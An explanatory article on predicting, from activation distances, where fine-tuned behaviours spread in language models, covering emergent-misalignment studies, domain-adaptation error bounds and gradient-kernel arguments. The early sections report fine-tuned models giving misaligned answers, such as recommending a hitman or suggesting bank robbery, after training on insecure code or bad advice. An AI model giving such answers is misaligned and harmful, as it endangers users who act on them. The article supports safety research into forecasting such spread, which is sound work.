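# Can representational distance predict where fine-tuned behaviours will spread in a language model?

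## What is being predicted: a trained behaviour, its spread and distance inside a model

Developers usually adapt a large language model to a purpose by fine-tuning it, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The model then often behaves in the new way on prompts that have little to do with that dataset. The spread of a trained behaviour is its appearance on prompts or tasks absent from the fine-tuning data (also called generalization, leakage or spillover). Spread can be the aim, as when a developer uses a few thousand polite answers to make a model polite everywhere. It can also be accidental, in which case the developer would like to know about it before training and releasing the model.

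One possible warning sign is a prompt's distance from the training prompts inside the model. A model turns each prompt into long lists of numbers, and prompts that it processes alike produce similar lists. If a trained behaviour spreads mainly to prompts whose lists resemble those of the training prompts, measuring this distance before fine-tuning could predict where the behaviour will appear.

### The insecure-code experiment

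The best-known case of unwanted spread comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues, who first released the finding in February 2025 and published it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. Each answer consisted of code with an undisclosed security hole. In one example, the user asks for a function that copies a file, and the function in the answer also gives every user of the computer full rights over the copy.

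The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on held-out coding tasks, as intended. The team then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and the team discarded incoherent answers. On a selected set of these questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate rose to about 50% when the later GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned, while weaker models showed almost no effect. One harmful answer suggested that a bored user look for expired medicines, and another recommended a hitman to someone tired of their husband. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment.

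One of their control models was fine-tuned on secure code written for the same 6,000 prompts, and it showed no similar misalignment. Because the prompts match, any distance computed from prompts alone is the same for both datasets. A developer therefore cannot use such a distance to predict whether the training will cause harm. At most, it can indicate which other prompts the training will affect, whatever the training teaches. Another control was trained on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching, and it also showed no broad misalignment.

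Other narrow datasets have the same surprising effect. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model fine-tuned on incorrect car-maintenance advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

The harm varies between prompts, and a distance measure would have to predict that variation. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when they asked for the reply in a Python template, a format close to the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports harmlessness scores from 73 to 99 out of 100, depending on the question. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment carried over well between subject areas as long as the task stayed the same, but weakened sharply when the task changed.

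### Measuring distance between activations

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it has one vector for each token, typically thousands of numbers long, called an activation or representation. To describe a whole prompt with one vector, a researcher has to choose a layer, then either pick one token or average over all of them. Researchers often pick the last token, because the model predicts the next token from there. Averaging includes more of the prompt but, as Zhang and colleagues note, can dilute the signal.

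The mean activation of a set of prompts is their centroid. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, take the centroid of the training prompts at a middle layer and measure how far each new prompt lies from it. Their measure is cosine distance, one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and two training prompts gave (3, 1) and (5, 3). Their centroid is (4, 2). Three new prompts compare as follows, with straight-line (Euclidean) distance alongside.

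| New prompt | Activation | Cosine distance to centroid | Euclidean distance to centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (8, 4) | 0.00 | 4.47 |
| B | (3, 4) | 0.11 | 2.24 |
| C | (−1, 2) | 1.00 | 5.00 |

Prompt A points in exactly the same direction as the centroid and is twice as long. Cosine distance ignores length, so it puts A nearest, while Euclidean distance puts B nearest. The two measures also disagree in real models. In a Gemma 3 model that Li and colleagues trained on insecure code, activations had an average length of about 62,000, while the cosines all fell between 0.95 and 0.99. Euclidean distance in that model mostly tracked length, and its correlation with harmful answers had the opposite sign from cosine distance's.

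Raw cosine distances can be small. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares system prompts, the fixed text placed before a user's message to set a role or context. It runs 10,000 web texts through the model under each system prompt, averages the activations at the final input token, and takes the cosine distance between that average and the one the model gives with no added system prompt. One of the resulting distances is 0.0221. A figure like that is meaningful only in comparison with other distances from the same model and layers. *Domain Divergences* (Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, 2020) also warns that geometric distances become less informative in high dimensions, where all points start to look equally far apart.

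A centroid also loses information. If half the training prompts concern medicine and half concern code, their mean may lie between the two groups and resemble neither. Formal divergences avoid this problem because they compare whole probability distributions, but they are harder to estimate.

### Three questions that researchers have put to distance

Researchers used distances to predict the behaviour of models long before emergent misalignment. Their work addresses three questions that are easy to run together.

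- Will a fixed model stay accurate on new data? A classifier learns to judge sentiment from book reviews, say, and then meets reviews of kitchen appliances. Kashyap and colleagues tested 12 divergence measures on 130 pairings of this general sort, to see which best predicted the drop in performance.
- Will a pre-trained model adapt well to a new task? Here a developer has many models to choose from and cannot afford to fine-tune them all. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Which Model to Transfer?*, survey scores that try to rank the candidates in advance. A good score correlates highly with the accuracy that each model reaches after training on the task.
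- Will a trained behaviour appear where nobody trained it? The insecure-code experiment belongs here.

A method that answers one of these questions may not answer another. When a fixed model meets new data, the model doesn't change, so the distance only has to indicate how far the rule it learned still applies. Choosing among pre-trained models does involve training, but on the same task that the score concerns. Forecasting spread requires predicting how training on one set of prompts will change the answers to a different set, which depends on what the training changes as well as on how similar the prompts are. Ding and colleagues distinguish their own subject from predicting errors on shifted data because the latter involves no further training.

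For a fixed model, a drop in accuracy can be measured from the model's own accuracy on data like its training data, or from the accuracy that a model trained on the new data would achieve. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) found that divergence predicted the second kind of drop better than the first, since the first also depends on whether the new data are harder.

Similarity can fail to predict the effects of fine-tuning. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) found no statistically significant correlation (0.112) between the textual similarity of training sets to evaluation tasks and the gain from fine-tuning. In *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026), training problems on the same topic as the test problems were more similar to them than problems that called for the same approach, but the same-approach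 problems helped more. Both studies measured similarity with a separate text model, so they are stronger evidence against using textual similarity as a predictor than against using distances inside the model being trained.

### What a forecast can claim

Li and colleagues forecast where a behaviour will appear. Given a training set, they predict which prompts will draw the most harmful answers. Zhao and colleagues instead forecast how broadly a behaviour will spread. They train it under one system prompt and define its narrowness as its rate under that prompt minus its average rate under other system prompts, excluding any that explicitly ask for it. If a model shows a habit in 90% of responses under the training prompt and 20% elsewhere, its narrowness is 70 points. A low score does not always mean broad spread, because a model that barely learned the habit also scores low. For example,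 a model that shows it in 10% of responses under the training prompt and 8% elsewhere scores 2 points.

A forecast can also be about which behaviour will appear at all. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) attempt this in *From Data to Behavior* for datasets that look harmless but give a model an unexpected preference, such as for pandas or Ronald Reagan. Without fine-tuning the model, they average its activations on the training examples, add a scaled copy of that average to its activations while it answers test questions, and count how often the preference shows up. The method uses a centroid (the average activation) but does not measure distance.

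A forecast made before training lets a developer reject or repair a dataset, while one made afterwards can still save the work of testing the model in every domain. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) study personas, which are consistent patterns of behaviour such as giving unsafe advice. They measure a persona's elicitation rate, the share of sampled responses in a domain that show the pattern, and use the rate in the training domain to predict the rate in another. They can make this prediction only after the model has been fine-tuned.

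Some results fall in between. Zhang and colleagues predicted the alignment scores of individual questions from activations recorded before fine-tuning, and accounted for 20–50% of the variation. But they needed scores from models already fine-tuned to fit the prediction rule. Any method that converts a distance into a percentage needs similar data. For example, a cosine distance of 0.02 can be converted into a rate only after someone has fine-tuned other models and measured which rates go with which distances.

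### Rankings and rates

Most papers in this field report one of four measures of success.

- Pearson correlation, from −1 to 1, measures how closely paired values follow a straight line.
- Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it measures only whether the two orderings agree.
- Kendall correlation takes all pairs of items and subtracts the share that the forecast puts in the wrong order from the share that it puts in the right order.
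- R² is one minus the ratio of the squared prediction error to the squared error of always guessing the average. It equals 1 for perfect prediction and falls below 0 when guessing the average would have done better.

Wang and colleagues' figures for the model Qwen3-14B show how far these can differ. Each rate is the percentage of answers that name the preferred item.

| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training | Predicted change | Actual change |
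|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 | +12.6 | +89.0 |
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 | +12.4 | +16.6 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 | +7.6 | +5.8 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 | +7.2 | −72.4 |

The predicted changes are in the same order as the actual ones, so the Spearman and Kendall correlations are both 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.79. But the method missed the Reagan rate by 76 points and got the direction wrong for New York City, and R² for the changes is only 0.07. With only four items, the perfect order may be luck, particularly as the top two predictions differ by 0.2 points. Wang and colleagues also took the best result from a range of scaling strengths, and someone forecasting before seeing the outcome might not pick the same strength.

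A correlation misses errors of this kind because the Pearson correlation does not change if every prediction is multiplied by ten or raised by thirty points. A ranking may be enough for a developer deciding which prompts to test first, but deciding whether a model is safe to release requires an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs.

A line fitted to convert predictions into rates may not work for a new model. Mukherjee and colleagues pooled five models and obtained an R² of at least 0.9 for unsafe advice in all ten pairs of domains they tried. When they fitted the line on four models and predicted the fifth, the median R² fell to 0.67, and R² was negative in 7 of the 50 tests. The lowest was −6.81, for a model trained on extreme-sports advice and tested on cooking, where the typical error was 14.3 percentage points. That score is so extreme partly because the same error lowers R² more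 when the true rates hardly vary.

The measured rate of unsafe responses also depends on the instructions used to judge them. Mukherjee and colleagues judged the same 547,156 responses under two sets of instructions, and classed 25.4% as unsafe under one and 4.3% under the other. The roughly linear relation between domains held under both.

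## What the error bounds of domain adaptation guarantee

The best-developed theory linking distance to a model's behaviour comes from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one distribution of inputs and used on another. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) proves an upper limit on how often such a model can be wrong on the new distribution. The result is meant for a classifier that stays fixed once trained, but one step of the proof compares any two classifiers, which can be the same model before and after fine-tuning.

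### The bound and its terms

The theorem deals with questions that have two possible answers, yes (1) and no (0). A domain is a distribution of inputs plus the correct answer for each input. A hypothesis, written h, is any function that gives a yes or no for every input. H is the class of hypotheses under consideration, for example every linear classifier on a fixed set of features. For any h in H, the theorem limits the target error:

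ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) is the source error, the probability that h answers wrongly on a random input from the source domain S, and ε_T(h) is the same probability for the target domain T.

The joint error, λ, is the lowest total of source error and target error that any single hypothesis in H achieves. It is small if one rule can handle both domains. Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory by classifying Amazon reviews as positive or negative. They treated λ as negligible in this task because a rule that weighs positive words against negative ones should work for both books and kitchenware. Measuring λ properly requires labelled examples from the target, and they point out that anyone with enough of those does not need to adapt a source classifier.

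The remaining term measures distance. A simpler quantity, the H-divergence, uses one hypothesis at a time. Each hypothesis marks out the set of inputs to which it answers yes, and that set may be more common in one domain than in the other. The H-divergence is twice the largest such difference:

d_H(S, T) = 2 × the largest value, over all h in H, of |Pr_S[h(x) = 1] − Pr_T[h(x) = 1]|

The HΔH-divergence applies the same formula to the sets of inputs on which two hypotheses in H disagree. Half of this divergence (the half-divergence, for short) is the largest difference, over all pairs in H, between a pair's disagreement rates on the source and on the target. It ranges from 0 to 1. If a classifier has a source error of 5%, the half-divergence is 0.2 and λ is 0.04, its target error is at most 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.29, or 29%.

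The divergence depends on H as well as on the data. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) describes two extremes. If H contains only "always yes" and "always no", any two domains are at distance zero. If H contains every possible function, the divergence becomes the total variation distance, which is zero only for identical distributions and which nobody can estimate reliably from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. Between these extremes, *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) shows two intermingled samples that a linear classifier cannot tell apart but a nonlinear one separates fairly well, so the same data are close under the linear class and far apart under the nonlinear one.

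### Estimating the divergence with a domain classifier

Ben-David and colleagues estimate the divergence from inputs alone, without correct answers, by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. They label every source input 0 and every target input 1, then look for the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes. If its error rate, averaged over the two domains, is e, half the divergence between the samples is 1 − 2e. This is 0 at an error rate of 50%, which is no better than guessing, 0.2 at 40%, and 1 for a perfect classifier.

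This estimate tends to be too low. Finding the best linear classifier is computationally intractable in general, so researchers use a good one, whose higher error lowers the estimate. A classifier drawn from H also estimates the H-divergence, which is at most as large as the HΔH-divergence in the theorem. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their linear domain classifier gives a lower bound on the divergence, although the theorem requires an upper bound. So a classifier that easily separates two sets of prompts shows that the guarantee is weak, but failure to separate them does not show that it is strong.

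Sample size is a further difficulty. When samples replace the true distributions, the bound gains a penalty of

4 √[(2D log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m]

where m is the number of inputs from each domain, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and D is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way. A linear classifier on the 1,600 word features in the review experiment has a VC dimension of 1,601. With 5,000 reviews per domain, the penalty is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take roughly 100 million reviews per domain. Ben-David and colleagues did not try to calculate a usable number from the full bound. They tested whether its shape matched the real error curves, as it broadly did.

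The problem is worse for activations. They are thousands of numbers long, so a linear classifier can almost always separate a few hundred prompts from a few hundred others perfectly, even when both sets come from the same distribution. Testing the classifier on fresh prompts corrects for this, but again gives only a lower estimate.

### The proof

The proof uses two facts. The first is a triangle inequality. If two rules disagree on an input, a third rule must disagree with at least one of them, so the rate at which the first two disagree is at most the sum of their rates of disagreement with the third.

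The other fact is the central lemma. Write ε_S(h, h′) for the rate at which h and h′ disagree on the source, and ε_T(h, h′) for the same rate on the target. For any two hypotheses in H,

|ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)| ≤ ½ d_HΔH(S, T)

This follows directly from the definition, because the half-divergence is the largest gap of this kind that any pair in H produces.

Let j be the hypothesis with the lowest joint error. The bound then takes four steps.

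1. By the triangle inequality, ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(j) + ε_T(h, j). Wherever h is wrong on the target, either j is wrong too or the two disagree.
2. By the central lemma, ε_T(h, j) ≤ ε_S(h, j) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T). This is the only step that moves from one domain to the other.
3. By the triangle inequality again, ε_S(h, j) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(j).
4. Adding these up gives ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(S, T) + ε_S(j) + ε_T(j), and the last two terms are λ.

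Correct answers play no part in the central lemma. It concerns only how often two rules differ, and this makes it relevant to spread.

### The central lemma applied to spread

The application below is an inference from the lemma, not a result published by Ben-David and colleagues. Let h and h′ label each prompt by whether the model's response shows the behaviour, before and after fine-tuning respectively. Their disagreement rate on the source is then the share of source prompts whose label changed. By the lemma, the share of target prompts whose label changed differs from the source share by at most half the divergence.

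If fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour on 90% of the training prompts and the half-divergence is 0.2, it also changes the behaviour on at least 70% of the target prompts. If the half-divergence is 1, the lemma allows any share of target prompts from 0 to 100%. When the original model never showed the behaviour, the share of changed prompts is the new elicitation rate.

Successful fine-tuning changes the model's answers to most of the training prompts, so the upper limit for the target is close to 100% or above it. The lemma can then guarantee that a behaviour will spread to nearby prompts, but not that it will stay away from distant ones, which is the guarantee a developer worried about unwanted spread would much prefer. For example, a model trained to answer cookery questions in French might learn to answer everything in French, or only cookery questions. Both outcomes fit the training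 data and are compatible with a half-divergence of 1 between cookery and law.

The lemma can also be used in reverse, to calculate a minimum distance from observed rates. If a behaviour changes on 80% of source prompts and 20% of target prompts, the half-divergence must be at least 0.6. The rates in the insecure-code experiment were roughly these, if we count insecure code and misaligned answers as a single behaviour and assume that the original model rarely showed it. This result is consistent with the lemma but does not test it, because coding tasks and questions about ruling the world are very easy to tell apart.

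The lemma is also a poor substitute for testing. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, 47 random target prompts are enough to estimate the changed share to within 20 percentage points with 95% confidence. The lemma gives the same margin when the half-divergence is 0.2. A distance is useful mainly before the fine-tuned model exists, but the developer must then guess the source rate as well.

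Three conditions have to hold, and for language models each is demanding.

The lemma needs yes-or-no outputs. A language model writes free text and may answer the same prompt differently each time, so someone has to decide which responses count as showing the behaviour. The randomness is less of a problem, because Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved a version of the lemma for outputs between 0 and 1, which can stand for the probability that a response shows the behaviour. Their proof uses the share of inputs on which the two outputs differ by more than a threshold t. Averaged over all t between 0 and 1, this share equals the average difference between the outputs. If the share is similar in both domains at every threshold, the average differences must therefore be close too.

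Both models must also belong to H. If H contains everything that a large network could compute, it can separate almost any two sets of prompts, which pushes the half-divergence towards 1. A small class, such as linear classifiers on one layer's activations, gives a more useful number but may not contain the fine-tuned model. If H contains only the two models, the bound is exact but useless, because calculating the divergence requires the rates that it is supposed to predict.

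Finally, both behaviours must be computable from the representation used to measure the divergence. Suppose a researcher measures it from the last token's activation at a middle layer of the original model. Later layers also use the activations of earlier tokens, so the final answer may depend on information missing from that one vector. Fine-tuning may also alter earlier layers, and the new model may then distinguish prompts that the old activations did not. *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, an earlier paper by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, described a good representation as crucial to training on one domain for use in another.

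### Large distances are compatible with any outcome

When the half-divergence is close to 1, the error bound is near or above 1, so it rules out almost no possible error rates. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) constructs examples in which the actual results differ as much as possible.

Here is one of their constructions with specific numbers. Source inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct source answer is "no" between 0.85 and 0.95 and "yes" everywhere else. Every hypothesis in H is a threshold rule, which answers "yes" below some cut-off and "no" above it. The best cut-off for the source is 0.85, with an error of 5%. All target inputs lie between 0.95 and 1, where this rule always answers "no", so its target error depends entirely on which answers are correct there.

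| | Correct target answer is yes | Correct target answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Source error of the rule | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Half-divergence | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Joint error λ | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Upper limit on target error | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Actual target error | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Both columns have the same distance and a low joint error, yet the rule is always wrong in the left-hand column and always correct in the right-hand one. One popular remedy is to give more weight to source examples that resemble the target. This fixes the rule in the left-hand column but breaks it in the right-hand one.

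The first impossibility theorem extends this example to every learning algorithm. The learner gets any number of labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues assume a low joint error and "covariate shift", meaning that any given input has the same correct answer in both domains. They then construct two possible sets of target answers that the learner cannot distinguish using its data. The error rates of any rule it outputs on these two sets add up to 1, so the rule is wrong at least half the time on at least one of them. A low joint error therefore does not guarantee success when the domains are far apart.

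### Small distances do not ensure correct answers

The companion theorem covers the opposite case, in which the divergence is tiny and the joint error is unrestricted. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues again use threshold rules, and their example can be restated with whole numbers. The source is the odd numbers from 1 to 1,999, where the correct answer is always no, and the target is the even numbers from 0 to 1,998, where it is always yes. No number belongs to both domains, so a single rule (yes for even, no for odd) is correct in both.

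Two threshold rules disagree on an unbroken stretch of numbers. Odd and even numbers alternate, so any such stretch contains nearly as many odd numbers as even ones, and the half-divergence is only 0.001. Yet a threshold rule with no source errors gets at least 999 of the 1,000 target numbers wrong. The bound still holds because λ is 0.999. All of this target's difficulty is in λ, which nobody can measure without target answers.

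Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of samples needed may grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the domains are related.

These results concern whether an answer is right, and they don't affect the lemma about spread. A small distance is still evidence that a change will spread, whether or not anyone wants it to. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with nerve agents, and the chosen layer hardly distinguishes these requests from a medical student's questions about toxicology. If the lemma's conditions hold, the refusals must spread to the student's questions. These refusals are errors because the student should get an answer, and λ is large because no rule based only on this layer can treat the two groups differently.

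### How a representation can hide a difference

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues reach a similar result with two simple intervals, which may seem less contrived than the example of odd and even numbers, where the correct answer alternates at every step. They were responding to a popular method that trains a network to give source and target inputs the same distribution of internal representations, in the hope that a classifier trained on source inputs will also work on target inputs.

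In their example, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct answer is yes above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct answer is yes below 1½. The rule "yes between −½ and 1½" is correct for both domains, so λ is 0 for a class that contains all intervals. A representation then adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so every measure of distance between the two distributions is zero.

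| Input | Domain | Correct answer | Representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | source | no | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | target | yes | 0.2 |
| −0.3 | source | yes | 0.7 |
| 1.7 | target | no | 0.7 |

The inputs −0.8 and 1.2 have the same representation but different labels, so a classifier that uses only the representation gets one of them wrong. The same is true at every point in the representation, so the source and target errors of any such classifier add up to exactly 1, and a classifier with no source error is wrong on every target input.

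The transformation lowers the half-divergence from 1 to 0 but raises λ from 0 to 1. The limit on target error for a perfect source classifier is therefore still 1, but it now comes from λ, which usually cannot be estimated, rather than from the divergence, which can. Two sets of prompts may likewise look close at one layer of a language model because that layer has lost or never computed the feature that separates them.

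Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the combined error. It uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are that runs from 0 to 1. Call this distance J_Y for the correct answers in the two domains and J_Z for the representations. If J_Y is at least as large as J_Z, then for any rule that reads the representation,

ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ (J_Y − J_Z)²

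Suppose the right policy is to refuse 90% of source prompts and 10% of target prompts, and the representations of the two sets have the same distribution. J_Y is then about 0.73, and the source and target error rates must add up to at least about 27%. This minimum can be far below the true total. In the example of the two intervals, half the answers are yes in both domains, so J_Y is 0 and the formula gives a minimum of 0, but the true total is 1.

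They also saw signs of the problem in real networks. When they trained image classifiers to align the representations of collections of handwritten and street-number digits, accuracy on the target rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, even though accuracy on the source kept improving. The collections contain the ten digits in different proportions, which is the situation the lower limit describes.

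### Other versions of the bound

Many later bounds keep the same form but use a different measure of distance. Redko and colleagues list more than twenty, and most include a term like λ that cannot be estimated without target labels. The main versions differ in what they assume.

| Version | Measure of distance | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| HΔH-divergence | Largest gap in disagreement over all pairs in H | Yes-or-no answers |
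| Discrepancy | Largest gap in average loss over all pairs in H | A bounded, symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality |
| Wasserstein | Least average distance needed to move one distribution onto the other | Outputs that change only gradually as the input or activation moves |
| PAC-Bayesian | Gap in disagreement averaged over random pairs | A probability distribution over hypotheses |
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | Expected log ratio of target to source probability | A log loss with a fixed maximum |

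The discrepancy equals the half-divergence when answers are yes or no, but it also works for scores. If fine-tuning moves a harm score by an average of 40 points on the source, and the discrepancy for absolute differences is 10 points, the average movement on the target is between 30 and 50 points. The error bound built on the discrepancy can also be tighter than the original bound. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, note that the error term in the original bound can be up to three times as large as in the new one.

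Germain and colleagues define a distance that averages over randomly drawn pairs of hypotheses, whereas the HΔH-divergence uses the worst pair. Their distance is never larger than half that divergence and is easier to estimate. However, it describes a typical pair from a population of models, such as the results of many training runs, and does not bound how much one particular fine-tuned model differs from its original.

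The Wasserstein version comes closest to the straight-line distances between activations that researchers often measure. Suppose neither model's output changes by more than K per unit of distance between activations. The difference between the two models' outputs then changes by at most 2K per unit, so the average difference on the target is within 2K times the Wasserstein distance of the average difference on the source. But K is hard to limit for a large network, where changing one word can turn a refusal into an answer. The distance between two centroids also can't replace the Wasserstein distance in the bound. It is never larger and can be much smaller, because centroids don't reflect how the prompts are spread out.

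In *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021), Nguyen, Tran and colleagues come nearer to how language models learn. Their bound covers any number of possible answers and uses the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. If that loss never exceeds M, the target loss is at most the source loss plus

(M / √2) × √(KL between the representations + KL between the answers given the representation)

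The second KL term has the same role as λ and also depends on target answers. The maximum M is also a problem for a language model. Nguyen and colleagues enforce it by giving every possible answer a minimum probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, M must be at least 11.5 for these minimum probabilities to add up to no more than 1. At M = 11.5, the bound allows the loss to rise by 2.6 when the KL divergence between the representations is just 0.1. That rise corresponds to a thirteenfold fall in the typical probability of the correct token.

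The cosine distance between centroids, which Li and colleagues use for emergent misalignment, appears in none of these bounds. If the activations of two sets of prompts differ only in one coordinate, which is always 100.0 in the first set and 100.1 in the second, the cosine distance between their centroids is almost zero. But a linear classifier separates the sets perfectly, so for linear classifiers the half-divergence is 1 and a change could in principle affect only one set. Fine-tuning may be unlikely to produce such a change, because it adjusts the model in small steps along gradients that the two sets largely share. The bounds don't depend on how training selects the new model, so any argument for cosine distance has to start from those gradients.

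## Why similar representations should share a learned change

Fine-tuning changes a model in many small steps. At each step, the training program calculates how the loss on a few examples depends on the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers), then changes them all slightly to reduce that loss. The model uses the same parameters for other prompts, so its outputs on those prompts change too. A short calculation gives the size of this side effect.

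### The effect of one step

Take a model with one numerical output f(x), such as a score for how strongly its answer to prompt x shows some behaviour. The gradient g(x) lists how fast this output changes with each parameter. Suppose the training data call for output y, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(y − f(x))². A step of gradient descent then adds the following to the parameters:

η × (y − f(x)) × g(x)

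Here η is the step size, also called the learning rate. For any other prompt x′, a small parameter movement changes the output by roughly the inner product of that movement with g(x′). Therefore

change in f(x′) ≈ η × (y − f(x)) × k(x, x′), with k(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

The function k is the tangent kernel. If k(x, x′) is positive, the output for x′ moves in the same direction as the output for x. If it is zero, the output for x′ does not change, and if it is negative, the output for x′ moves in the opposite direction. The neglected terms are proportional to η², so they matter little when the step is small.

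*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) derives the equivalent formula for a classifier, which gives each possible answer a score. A language model likewise scores each possible next token. In this formula, the error is the gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, and an extra factor converts changes in score into changes in log-probability. In one demonstration, a single training step on a handwritten 4 made the model more likely to classify a 9 as a 4 but had almost no effect on its predictions for a 0.

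Converting scores into probabilities makes rates harder to predict than the scores themselves. Adding 1 to the log-odds of a behaviour raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises a probability of 1% to only 2.7%. Two prompts with the same kernel value can therefore have very different changes in elicitation rate.

### From gradients to activations

The gradient of a large model has billions of entries, and an activation has only thousands. They coincide in one simple case. Suppose the developer freezes everything except a last layer that computes a weighted sum of the activation a(x), so that f(x) = w · a(x). The gradient with respect to the weights w is then the activation itself, and

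k(x, x′) = a(x) · a(x′) = |a(x)| × |a(x′)| × cosine of the angle between them

This is the best theoretical reason to expect representational similarity to matter. It also shows where cosine distance should fail. Suppose the training prompt has activation (1, 0), its output is 1 too low, and the step size is 0.1. The step adds (0.1, 0) to the weights, with these effects:

| Activation | Change in output | Cosine distance from (1, 0) | Euclidean distance from (1, 0) |
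|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the training prompt | +0.10 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | +0.08 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| (0, 1) | 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| (2, 0) | +0.20 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| (−1, 0) | −0.10 | 2.0 | 2.00 |

Among activations of length 1, the change falls linearly as cosine distance rises. But (2, 0) changes twice as much as the training prompt, even though its cosine distance is zero. Under this kernel, a prompt at a cosine distance of 1 is unaffected, and beyond that the change reverses. The farthest point, (−1, 0), changes as much as the training prompt but in the opposite direction.

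Length may matter less in real language models, because most of them rescale each activation to a standard size before using it in the next computation. That favours cosine distance over the raw inner product. The reversal is probably rare too, because the cosines Li and colleagues measured in Gemma 3 were between 0.95 and 0.99. But with activations of equal length, the simple kernel predicts that each of those prompts changes by 95–99% as much as a prompt at the centroid. Actual rates of harmful answers vary far more between questions than that, so the last-layer argument can't explain the variation on its own.

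The argument gives some support to using centroids. With many training prompts, the first step changes f(x′) by the sum of their effects. If all the prompts have the same error, that sum is proportional to the inner product of a(x′) with their centroid. This proportionality fails when the errors differ. Suppose training raises the output at (1, 0) and lowers it at (0, 1) by the same amount. The weights then move in the direction (1, −1), so the output for a prompt at the centroid, (0.5, 0.5), does not change.

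Developers usually train earlier layers too. For a weight matrix in the middle of the network, the chain rule of calculus gives a contribution to the kernel with two factors:

(inner product of the activations entering the layer) × (inner product of the backward signals)

The backward signal lists how fast the final output changes with each of the layer's outputs. The full kernel sums such products over every pair of tokens in the two prompts and over every trained layer, so it depends on which layers the developer trains. Two prompts may have nearly the same activations at some layer and still have a small kernel if later layers use those activations differently. A distance between last-token activations captures only one factor of the product, for one pair of tokens at one layer. Comparing the gradients themselves keeps the information that this distance omits, and some researchers have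 used gradient similarity to predict which facts fine-tuning alters.

### A lower limit on spillover

The kernel formula describes one training step. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about the end of training for a model fine-tuned on a few examples. Unlike the domain-adaptation bounds, its theorem uses the fact that gradient descent produced the new model.

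They define spillover as half the average squared change in the model's output over some evaluation distribution:

spillover = ½ × average of (f_after(x) − f_before(x))²

This measure counts every change, whether or not it resembles the trained behaviour, so a prompt that moves in the opposite direction to the training prompts adds as much spillover as one that moves with them.

The theorem also uses a measure of how much the training examples and the evaluation inputs depend on the same parameter directions. The gradients at the training examples span a set of directions in parameter space called the fine-tuning tangent space. The tangent-space overlap, γ, is the smallest root-mean-square change in output over the evaluation inputs, to first order, that a unit step in this space can produce. If γ is large, any unit step in this space changes the evaluation outputs substantially.

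Let R be the size of the initial errors on the training examples (the square root of the sum of their squares). Let σ be the most that one unit of parameter movement can change the training outputs, again measured as a root of summed squares. For some positive constant c, Awasthi and colleagues prove that

spillover ≥ c × (γ × R / σ)²

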